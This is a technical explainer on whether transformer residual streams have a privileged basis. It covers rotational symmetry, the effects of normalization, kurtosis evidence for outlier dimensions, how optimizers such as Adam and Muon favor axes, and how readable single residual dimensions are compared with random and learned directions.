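# What a privileged basis in the residual stream would mean for interpretability methods

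## What a privileged basis is and why the residual stream was assumed to lack one

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that a neural network's architecture or training makes different from randomly chosen axes. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and to interpret it, researchers need to know whether the individual numbers are worth examining. They usually assumed that the individual numbers in a transformer's residual stream were not worth examining.

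Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. Both parts read the vector, compute a result and add it back. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the vector at any depth as holding everything the model has computed about the token so far. In a mid-sized model, the vector may have 4,096 coordinates. A basis is any set of independent directions that can be combined to build every vector in the space. The coordinates that the model's weights use are called the residual dimensions, and together they form the native basis.

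### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a model represents properties of its input as directions in this space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls these properties features and writes a vector as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. In the classic example, which uses word embeddings (the vectors a model learns for individual words), "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The vector is a linear function of the features, but the features may depend nonlinearly on the text.

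A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The interference does little harm when most features are absent most of the time. In a small demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five such rarely active features in two dimensions, and it arranged them as a pentagon.

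A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds the results to reconstruct the original vector. Training minimizes the reconstruction error. To keep the latents sparse, some versions penalize the sum of their absolute values (an L1 penalty), while TopK versions keep only the k largest. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, motivates it partly on the grounds that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with single coordinates.

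### The definition

That expectation rests on a distinction that Elhage and colleagues draw in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argue that if features are directions, the coordinate axes are a poor choice of directions to examine in word embeddings. One could apply a random invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that come next, and get an identical model with different coordinates. They call such a basis non-privileged. A basis is privileged when something in the architecture breaks this symmetry and makes features more likely to align with the axes. They give word embeddings and the transformer residual stream as examples of non-privileged bases, and the neurons of convolutional networks and transformer MLPs as examples of privileged ones. They generally reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of a privileged basis.

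Rotational symmetry is usually broken by an activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative values with zero, so it maps (3, −1) to (3, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45° first gives (2.83, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged because both values are positive. Rotating back then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The result depends on the axes, and adjusting the neighboring weights cannot, in general, remove that dependence.

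Two more terms describe how closely features follow the axes. A representation is basis-aligned if every feature direction is a single coordinate, such as (0, 1, 0, 0). It is partially basis-aligned if every feature direction is sparse, using only a few coordinates, such as (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6). Both require a privileged basis, but having one does not guarantee either. Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis "a minimal condition" for it to make sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable. Superposition is one reason a neuron may still not be interpretable. If there are more features than axes, some features must share axes, and single neurons then respond to several unrelated things.

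The definition requires that the axes differ from other directions and that something encourages features to align with them. An activation function plausibly causes both. Something else could make the axes different without encouraging features to align with them, so the wider definition at the start of this section requires only the difference.

### The symmetry argument

The case against a privileged basis in the residual stream starts from the architecture. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a learned matrix, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, so these matrices can compensate for a change of axes. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove a precise version of this in *SliceGPT*. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection that preserves all lengths and angles,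 so that its transpose Rᵀ undoes it. The proof changes the model as follows.

1. The embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector x, now supplies Rx.
2. Between layers, a normalization step divides the vector by a multiple of its length. Rotation leaves the length alone, so the output of this step is simply the old output, rotated.
3. A layer reads the stream through some matrix A. Replace A with ARᵀ. The layer then receives ARᵀRx = Ax, the same numbers as before.
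4. The layer's internal computation, nonlinear parts included, runs on those same numbers and gives the same result.
5. The layer writes its result to the stream through a matrix B. Replace B with RB. Where the layer used to add z, it now adds Rz, and Rx + Rz = R(x + z), so the stream stays consistently rotated.
6. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, gets the same treatment as A. The rotation cancels and the scores are the ones the original model gives.

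A two-dimensional example shows that rotating the residual stream, along with the weights that read from and write to it, changes its coordinates but not the model's output. Let the stream be x = (3, 1) and let a layer read it with weights (1, 0), which gives 3. After a 45° rotation, the stream is (1.41, 2.83), the weights are (0.71, 0.71), and the product is still 3, up to rounding. Suppose the layer then adds (0, 2), so that the original stream holds (3, 3). The rotated layer adds (−1.41, 1.41), so the rotated stream holds (0, 4.24), which is (3, 3) rotated by 45°. If the weights of later layers are rotated in the same way, the two models produce the same output, even though the first coordinate of the stream is 3 in one and 0 in the other.

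If the architecture works the same way under any choice of axes, we might expect training to settle on an arbitrary one. A feature would then point in a random direction and contribute, on average, about 1/√d of its magnitude to each coordinate. That is under 3 percent for a stream of 1,280 dimensions, the width Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used in their experiments. Trained models have a few outlier dimensions that don't fit this prediction, although the symmetry argument supports it.

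### What normalization does to the argument

Normalization rules out most of the invertible linear transformations that the loosest form of the argument allows, such as those that stretch some directions more than others. For example, doubling the first coordinate of (3, 1) gives (6, 1). Dividing by the length and then undoing the stretch yields (0.49, 0.16) instead of the original model's (0.95, 0.32). The result is 0.52 times the correct values, while for (1, 3) the factor is 0.88. Since the error varies from token to token, no fixed change to the weights can correct it. Rotations avoid the problem because they preserve length. *DOTResize* (2025), a paper on shrinking models, handles more general matrices only by splitting off a rotation, passing it through the normalization, and routing the remainder around it.

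The symmetry is exact for RMSNorm, the normalization in many recent models, if it only divides the vector by its root mean square. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) point out in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, this singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which a rotation would generally move. This breaks the symmetry only slightly, because it affects one direction out of thousands, and that direction favors no coordinate over any other. Both normalizations usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called the gain.

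Ashkboos and colleagues show how to remove both complications from a trained model. They fold the subtraction of the mean into the matrices that write to the stream, and the gains into the matrices that read from it. The converted model computes the same function, and its stream can be rotated freely. To compress the model, they rotate the stream onto the directions along which it varies most and delete the rest. This can remove up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on tasks given without worked examples.

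There is much less freedom to change the basis if the gains are left in place. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if an RMSNorm model's gains distinguish every dimension, the only changes permitted are reordering the dimensions and flipping their signs. A LayerNorm model permits reordering, but its signs can only be flipped all together. The gains distinguished every dimension in all five public models he checked. When he flipped the signs of individual dimensions in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, its output scores shifted by more than 100, while permitted changes in other models shifted them by about 0.0001. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts gains among the parts of a model that can resist a rotation, along with an output matrix that is frozen during training. That seems right for a network that must keep those parts as they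 are. But one can fold away the gains of a finished network, so they are better regarded as part of how its weights are stored than as part of what it computes.

Elhage and colleagues also tested the symmetry in their 2023 paper. They trained a 200-million-parameter transformer with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector, then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The rotation tended to raise the test loss, which was about 3.02 nats beforehand, but by far less than the loss varies between training runs with different random starts, so the symmetry holds almost exactly despite rounding errors.

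### A test for interpretability methods

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude from symmetries like this one that if a quantity changes when the weights are rewritten without changing the model's function, it is a property of how the weights are written, not of the function. For the residual stream, this means we can test a method by rotating the model and checking whether the result changes. Directions that rotate with the model count as the same result. The table applies this test to some common methods and, for comparison, shows the effect of stretching the activations along a single native axis.

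| Method | After a rotation | After stretching one axis | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one coordinate | Changes | Changes only in scale | Rotation mixes coordinates |
| Cosine similarity | Same | Changes | Depends on angles |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Same | Changes | Ranks directions by variance |
| Linear probe, no penalty | Same | Same | Probe weights can compensate |
| Linear probe, ridge penalty | Same | Changes | Penalty depends on the length of the weight vector |
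| Ridge probe after scaling each dimension | Changes | Same | Scaling uses the native axes |
| SAE training objective | Same | Changes | Measures error by ordinary distance |

A linear probe is a weighted sum of coordinates, fitted to predict some property of the input. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes a short proof that a probe with access to the whole vector can give the same output after a rotation if its weights are rotated too. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, which rotation doesn't change. For example, the weights (1, 0) and their rotated version (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1. An L1 penalty, which favors probes that use few coordinates, is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so fitting a sparse probe this way can give different results after a rotation.

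Ridge regression also gives a different result after a rotation if the researcher first scales every dimension to the same spread, a routine step in data analysis. Suppose two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Scaling them makes the cloud of data points round. If the data is rotated by 45° before scaling, however, both coordinates have a standard deviation of about 7.1, and dividing each by 7.1 leaves the cloud ten times longer than it is wide. The rotation therefore changes how the ridge penalty affects the two directions, which changes the fitted probe.

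Rotating the residual stream does not change an SAE's objective if one also rotates the decoder directions and counter-rotates the encoder. The latents stay the same, so the sparsity penalty does too, and the reconstruction error keeps its length. Yao and colleagues note that the objective does depend on the axes of the latent space, where the L1 penalty allows only reordering and sign changes. This dependence is deliberate, because reconstruction error alone could not separate one set of feature directions from a rotated mixture of them. The result in the table concerns only the objective, so an optimizer that treats each weight separately could still make training depend on the residual stream's native axes.

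"Basis-free" means unaffected by rotation, and most methods described this way would give different answers after a stretch. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason not to require more. If a similarity measure ignores every invertible linear change, it cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are data points, provided the data points are linearly independent. Rotation is the right standard only for the residual stream itself. Inside an attention head, the model compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product, so any invertible change to one can be offset by a change to the other. Cosine similarity between keys can therefore change while the attention scores stay the same, whereas cosine similarity in the stream is unaffected by rotation.

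A training run produces one set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the resulting model, even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who wants to generalize from such a fact must first show that it is stable across training runs. A method that fails the rotation test may still give useful answers if training has made the native axes special in a way that matters for the method. The symmetry argument cannot settle whether training has done so, because it concerns the functions a transformer can compute and leaves open which of the equivalent sets of weights training will find.

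## What outlier dimensions show about the residual stream's axes

Training makes some of the native axes unusual. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, and Elhage and colleagues started from this result in their 2023 experiments. Calling such axes "privileged" can mean three different things.

- **Architectural:** the network's operations treat the axes differently from other directions, as ReLU does with neurons.
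- **Statistical:** activations measured along the axes look different from activations measured along random directions.
- **Semantic:** single axes carry meaning, so that one coordinate tells a researcher something about the text.

Outliers establish the statistical claim. They leave the architectural claim open, because training could produce them even if the architecture favors no axis. They also leave the semantic claim open, because a coordinate that holds the value 50 for every token is extremely unusual but carries no information about which token the model is processing.

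### Three patterns of large values

An outlier dimension has large values across many inputs and positions, while massive activations are more local. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, describe massive activations as appearing in particular layers, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. A dimension can also have a large constant offset, which means its value is large and nearly the same everywhere. Suppose one dimension has values of 50, 51 and 49 on three tokens, and another has values of −40, 3 and 55. Subtracting each dimension's average removes almost everything from the first and little from the second, so only the second can do much to distinguish the tokens.

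Real models mix these patterns. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that the same few dimensions in GPT-2 Medium are large at every position and most extreme at the first token.

### The kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter transformer and counted any value above 6 or below -6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 dimensions had at least one outlier over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

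Randomly oriented features would rarely do this. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. With 1,280 dimensions, a feature would need a magnitude of about 215 to produce a value of 6 on a typical coordinate, and it would then produce values of similar size on most of the others.

To avoid relying on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average square. They computed it across the 1,280 coordinates of each token, then averaged over many tokens. Sampling every coordinate from a Gaussian and rescaling the result gives a random direction. The sum of many such directions also has Gaussian coordinates, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If 1,279 coordinates come from a standard Gaussian and the last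 is an outlier of 20, the kurtosis rises to about 74.

A kurtosis above 3 shows that the basis is privileged, but a basis can also be privileged when the kurtosis is 3. If every coordinate carried its own feature and all the feature strengths followed the same Gaussian distribution, the representation would be perfectly aligned with the basis and its kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. The test also uses only one token at a time, so it can't distinguish a constant offset from a dimension that varies across tokens.

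The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails therefore come from how the activations align with the native axes.

### What normalization and rounding contribute

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outlier dimensions, because it subtracts the mean and applies a separate gain to each dimension. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain. The model performed as well as before, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

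Another suspect was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. Keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might avoid the loss. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which counts against this explanation for the forward pass, but rounding could still matter for the gradients during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

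1. In the shared-rotation model, every layer applies the same rotation when it writes to the residual stream and undoes it when it reads. All layers compute in one set of axes, while the stream between them uses another.
2. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share axes.

Both models performed about as well as the baseline, and in both the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. When the vector was rotated back into the axes the layers compute in, the heavy tails reappeared at full strength in the shared-rotation model, but the independent-rotations model had only small tails. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the layers' weights and become large only when many layers use the same axes. A transformer of this size can apparently reach its normal loss without them.

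Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded that the cause was Adam, the optimizer used to train the models. It was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes, but they did not rule out a further mechanism they had not identified.

### How the optimizer favors axes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this turns a gradient of (3, 1) into a step of (1, 1), ignoring the learning rate. Rotating the coordinates by 45° turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83), which Adam also turns into (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in proportion to the gradient, so it moves the same way in either set of coordinates.

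*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect training with Adam, but rotating them can. Sweeney found that RMSNorm with distinct gains also permits only reorderings and sign flips. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but used rotated coordinates inside their attention heads. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged on the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent.

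Changing only the optimizer tests whether this dependence produces outliers. A 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories reached an excess kurtosis above 100 with Adam. The same model stayed near 0 when trained using SGD with momentum, though it needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul and colleagues found a similar difference in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, where kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5.0 with SGD with momentum, and 3.2 with plain SGD.

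SGD is too slow for training most language models, so Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that computes its averages and step in rotated coordinates. It draws a fixed random rotation for each group of weights, applies it to each gradient, and rotates the resulting step back. They combined it with "softmax-1", which adds 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax so that a head can attend to almost nothing. Ordinary softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to often puts its weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink.

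The table gives the mean kurtosis across layers for two 130-million-parameter models, both with a single normalization gain.

| Optimizer and attention | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, softmax | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

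Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was nearly the same in all four rows. In GPT-2, the optimizer mainly affected the outliers at later tokens, and softmax the extremes at the first token, which supports treating outlier dimensions and massive activations separately. Kaul and colleagues go further and call outliers and first-token attention unrelated. The Llama results do not fit that claim well, because OrthoAdam had no effect there until it was combined with softmax-1.

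Adam is not the only cause either, since separate normalization gains for each dimension can apparently favor the axes without it. In shorter GPT-2 runs with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, kurtosis was 3.0 with a single gain but 381 with one gain per dimension. The effect of ordinary softmax is harder to explain. It acts on attention scores, which do not change when the stream is rotated, so it could encourage a large vector, but something else in training must align that vector with an axis.

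### By-product or function

If outliers are a by-product of training, removing them should not harm the model. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) take this view in *S²D*. They found that outliers became more severe from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three families of vision models, each trained more extensively than the last. They attribute this to prolonged training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The families differ in more than training length, so the trend is weaker evidence than the experiments that changed only the optimizer.

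In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) argues that massive activations serve a function. He tested whether they arise because one residual stream has to serve as both workspace and output. His models have a scratch stream, which layers can partly erase, and a protected stream, which layers can only add to and which alone supplies the final prediction. Massive activations still formed in the protected stream. At 290 million parameters, its largest dimension was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard transformer. But that dimension was more concentrated at the first token, where it was 3.4 times its average size, compared with 1.0 times in the standard model. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this first-token ratio to 4.7.

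The result counts against one by-product explanation, the stream's double role, but it provides little evidence about the optimizer, which was the same in every model. The outlier was also on the same dimension in both streams. The map that carries content from the scratch stream to the protected one starts as the identity, so some of the outlier may have passed through it. A standard model with normalized queries and keys reached a similar loss with a first-token figure of only 0.13, so models of this size can perform similarly without the pattern. Vemula trained one model per configuration.

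In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that trained models use these values. They studied models that mix standard attention layers with ones that need less compute, and found massive activations that peak just before the standard layers. In one case they traced the whole sequence. A layer writes a large value at one token, the next layer's attention concentrates on that token, and an update of opposite sign then cancels most of the value. In six models, setting the first token's four largest coordinates to zero before each standard attention layer cut average accuracy by 22 to 64 percent. Zeroing four random coordinates instead left performance close to normal in the two models where they tried it.

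None of this requires the large value to lie on an axis. Rotating a finished model with 1,280 dimensions can turn a value of 200 on one coordinate into roughly 5.6 on each, without changing the function the model computes. Deleting the original direction would then do the same damage, although no single coordinate would stand out. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes massive activations as emerging abruptly in one layer and then keeping a stable direction, which would also be true after rotation. The random coordinates in Su and colleagues' control also had much smaller values than the outlier coordinates they deleted, so the comparison shows that large components matter but doesn't establish that the axes do.

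Training experiments support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues trained a model without massive activations and found that its attention sinks persisted. In the heads with sinks, the large query and key values were spread over many channels instead of a few. The independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues also reached its normal loss with almost no outliers on the axes. It may still have had one dominant direction between the axes, which principal component analysis could find but kurtosis would miss. Overall, the evidence suggests that models often use a large component, and that the optimizer and the gains largely determine whether it lies along an axis.

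### Models trained with Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes the averaged gradient into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold orthogonal directions and Σ holds their strengths, then steps along UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths equal. Singh proves that when the coordinates are rotated, Muon's update rotates with them, unlike Adam's.

Several large models have been trained with Muon. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports training a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant called MuonClip, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other examples. But *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream.

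That exception matters. Park and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and measured excess kurtosis:

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam throughout | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings and a single normalization gain | 67 |
| The same, plus a learned matrix that mixes the embedding dimensions | 0.04 |

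The usual combination of Muon and Adam reduced the value only slightly, and only the full recipe brought it to about zero. Park and colleagues then trained a model on a trillion tokens with that recipe, and outliers still did not appear.

The optimizer also matters in other comparisons, though by varying amounts. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Muon had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation among the optimizers compared, and higher learning rates raised the ratio. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) tested SOAP, another optimizer that does not simply rescale each weight separately. In a standard architecture, SOAP gave a kurtosis of 5.1, compared with 43.6 for one Adam setting. With gated attention, the two were about equal, at 16.7 and 16.0.

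Changing the optimizer after pretraining has much less effect on outliers. Chavan and colleagues found that switching an AdamW-trained vision model to Muon left large outliers in place. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two. A method that depends on outlier dimensions may therefore fail on a model pretrained with a recipe like Park and colleagues', yet work on one that switched to Muon only after pretraining. Measuring kurtosis in each layer, before and after a random rotation, is a more reliable guide than knowing which optimizer was used.

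## Whether single residual dimensions can be read directly

To interpret a model by reading its residual dimensions one at a time, a researcher needs more than a few unusual axes. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The native basis is privileged.
2. Features therefore align with its axes.
3. A single residual dimension therefore reveals more about the text than a random direction does.
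4. It reveals enough that researchers can do without learned directions, such as those of a probe or a sparse autoencoder.

The kurtosis experiments establish the first step in the statistical sense. Each later step needs separate evidence, which supports a weak version of the third step and counts against the fourth.

### Why a privileged axis may carry several features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested how far a privileged basis pulls features onto its axes. They trained small networks to squeeze ten features through five hidden neurons and then reconstruct them:

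h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the strengths of the ten features, and each feature counts 0.75 times as much in the loss as the one before. The first ReLU makes the five neurons a privileged basis. For each setting, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

| Chance that a feature is active | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
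| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three features have their own neuron, and three more share two neurons |
| 15% | Two features have their own neuron, and five share three neurons |
| 12% | One feature has its own neuron, and six share four neurons |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features share all five neurons |
| 4% or less | Each feature uses a pair of neurons |

The basis is privileged in every row, but the neurons go from representing one feature each to representing several. The ReLU still has an effect at the sparse end, where every feature uses two neurons instead of all five. Five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature. Many features of language, such as a particular surname or legal term, are rare, so a language model probably resembles the bottom of the table more than the top.

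The percentages should not be applied to real models, because the hidden ReLU does not help the network do this task. If the hidden layer has a bias, training sets it so that every neuron stays positive and the ReLU has no effect. The experiment does show that features can fail to align with single axes even when an activation function acts on those axes. Residual dimensions have no activation function, so the pressure on features to align with them comes only from weaker sources such as Adam.

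### Comparisons with random directions

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports an early test on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. For each direction, GPT-4 described the text fragments on which it was most active, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activity on other fragments. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Residual dimensions scored no better than random directions. SAE features scored higher than both, and higher than directions from principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions with non-Gaussian activity. This lead shrank with depth. SAE features were level with ICA in layer 4 and scored only slightly higher than the alternatives in the final layer.

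The same paper includes a search for the residual dimension that best represents an apostrophe. Three of the four most extreme dimensions at an apostrophe (two positive and two negative) were outlier dimensions. Reading coordinates directly can therefore mislead, because the largest value at one token often belongs to a dimension that is large at most tokens. The fourth dimension's highest values occurred mostly at apostrophes, but apostrophes explained very little of its activity in the middle and lower range.

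These scores come from 150 directions per method and depend on what the language models of 2023 could describe, so a small advantage could easily go undetected. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for one with a more sensitive method, which compares models in pairs. They studied 12 models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers and three were versions of Mamba, which replaces attention with another mechanism.

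1. They ran both models on the same 627 sentences and averaged the residual vectors over the tokens of each sentence, so that every dimension had one value per sentence.
2. For each dimension of the target model, they found the single dimension of the source model that correlated with it most strongly on a training set, ignoring the sign.
3. They measured the correlation of each matched pair on held-out sentences and averaged over all the target dimensions.
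4. They applied a random rotation to the source model's activations and repeated the matching.

The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after rotation. If the native axes were arbitrary, rotation would have made no difference. The advantage is small, since these correlations account for about 7 and 6 percent of the variance, but it appeared in all 12 comparisons between Pythia-160M and another model. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starts had a higher correlation, 0.30, and rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

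The team then replaced the target model with brain activity, recorded by fMRI while people read the same sentences. They also used linguistic labels and ratings as targets.

| Target | Native minus random correlation | Models in which native was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
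| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The brain correlations were low in absolute terms, at 0.065 and 0.071 with native axes. Brain recordings are noisy, and even the most reliable locations in the scans correlated with themselves at only about 0.1 between sessions.

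De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear probes for the linguistic targets. In every model, the probe weights had higher kurtosis in the native basis than after random rotations, so the weight was concentrated in fewer dimensions. They followed five sizes of Pythia through training, with two random starts of each size. The native advantage averaged 0.003 before training, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens. The effect therefore comes mostly from training rather than the architecture.

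### Whether a few large dimensions could explain the gap

High-variance dimensions could lower the random score by themselves. Suppose one of 1,000 dimensions has a standard deviation of 100 and all the others have 1. After a random rotation, the outlier contributes a standard deviation of about 3.2 to a typical coordinate, and the other dimensions together contribute about 1, so the coordinate correlates at about 0.95 with the outlier. The rotated coordinates are then nearly copies of one another and match most targets poorly, even if the other native axes are arbitrary.

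Scaling every dimension to the same spread before rotating prevents this. Scaling afterwards does not help, because correlation does not depend on scale. The supplement to de Varda and colleagues' paper says they standardized each dimension after splitting the data, then describes the rotations. This suggests that they scaled before rotating, but they do not say so explicitly. They also left out the first token and any final punctuation or special token, because massive activations there inflated the results. The order also matters for the probe result, because ridge regression on scaled dimensions depends on which axes are scaled. Repeating both analyses without the outlier dimensions would show how much of the advantage comes from ordinary dimensions.

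### Differences between training runs

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), from earlier in the year, seems to contradict any agreement between models' native axes. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random starts. For pairs of copies, he fitted the rotation that best maps one copy's activations onto the other's, and he concluded that these rotations look uniformly random. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed the later layers of another worse than a constant guess would. After the fitted rotation was applied, the SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

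Two of McCann's three tests cannot distinguish a random rotation from a random reordering of the axes, and a reordering would leave single coordinates just as readable. The first test measures the distance between the fitted matrix and the identity matrix, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. McCann found an average of 31.99. A random rotation of 512 dimensions should give 32.00, and a random reordering about 31.97. The second test compares eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which a rotation turns. Both a random rotation and a random reordering of this many axes spread their eigenvalues almost evenly around the unit circle.

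The third test does distinguish them. McCann searched for the reordering closest to each fitted rotation and found an average distance of 29.6, where a pure reordering would give 0. The squared distance equals 2 × 512 minus twice the sum of the matched entries, so those entries average about 0.14, compared with 1 for axes that correspond exactly. If they averaged 0, the distance would be 32. McCann attributes even this small improvement over 32 to the search, which would find some good matches in any random matrix.

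The two studies are compatible if the axes of different training runs are almost unrelated but share a slight tendency. A correlation gap of 0.02 could easily disappear in a measure that covers the whole matrix, and so could a strong match in a few dimensions. If five of the 512 dimensions matched perfectly, the distance to the nearest reordering would fall by only about half a percent. In practice, a researcher who has worked out what dimension 100 does in one model should not expect to find a counterpart in the next training run.

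### Comparisons with learned directions

Single dimensions do slightly better than random directions, but not well enough to replace learned ones. De Varda and colleagues trained a rotation to maximize the matching score and tested it on held-out data. It beat the native basis on every target in all 12 models, and they summarize the results as "random < native ≪ optimal".

When the target is a single linguistic label, only one axis of the rotated basis matters, so finding the best rotation amounts to learning a linear direction. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks together reached average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78 on the five groups of tasks, within 0.015 of what separate rotations achieved. The same space therefore contains a much better set of axes for these properties, but finding it requires training data.

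The gap was smaller for brain responses. Across all the language-responsive locations in the scans, the random, native and optimal correlations were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. In both, the native correlation was about a third of the way from random to optimal.

Even the native scores overstate how well individual dimensions can be read directly. The matching procedure uses labelled examples to search every dimension for the one that best fits the target, but someone who picks a dimension and tries to work out its meaning has no such help. A dimension can also score higher than random directions and still respond to several unrelated properties, as the authors point out.

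### What outlier dimensions encode

Outlier dimensions might be an exception, because they stand out without any search and models often depend on them. But deleting a dimension only tests whether the model needs it, not whether its value carries readable information about the text.

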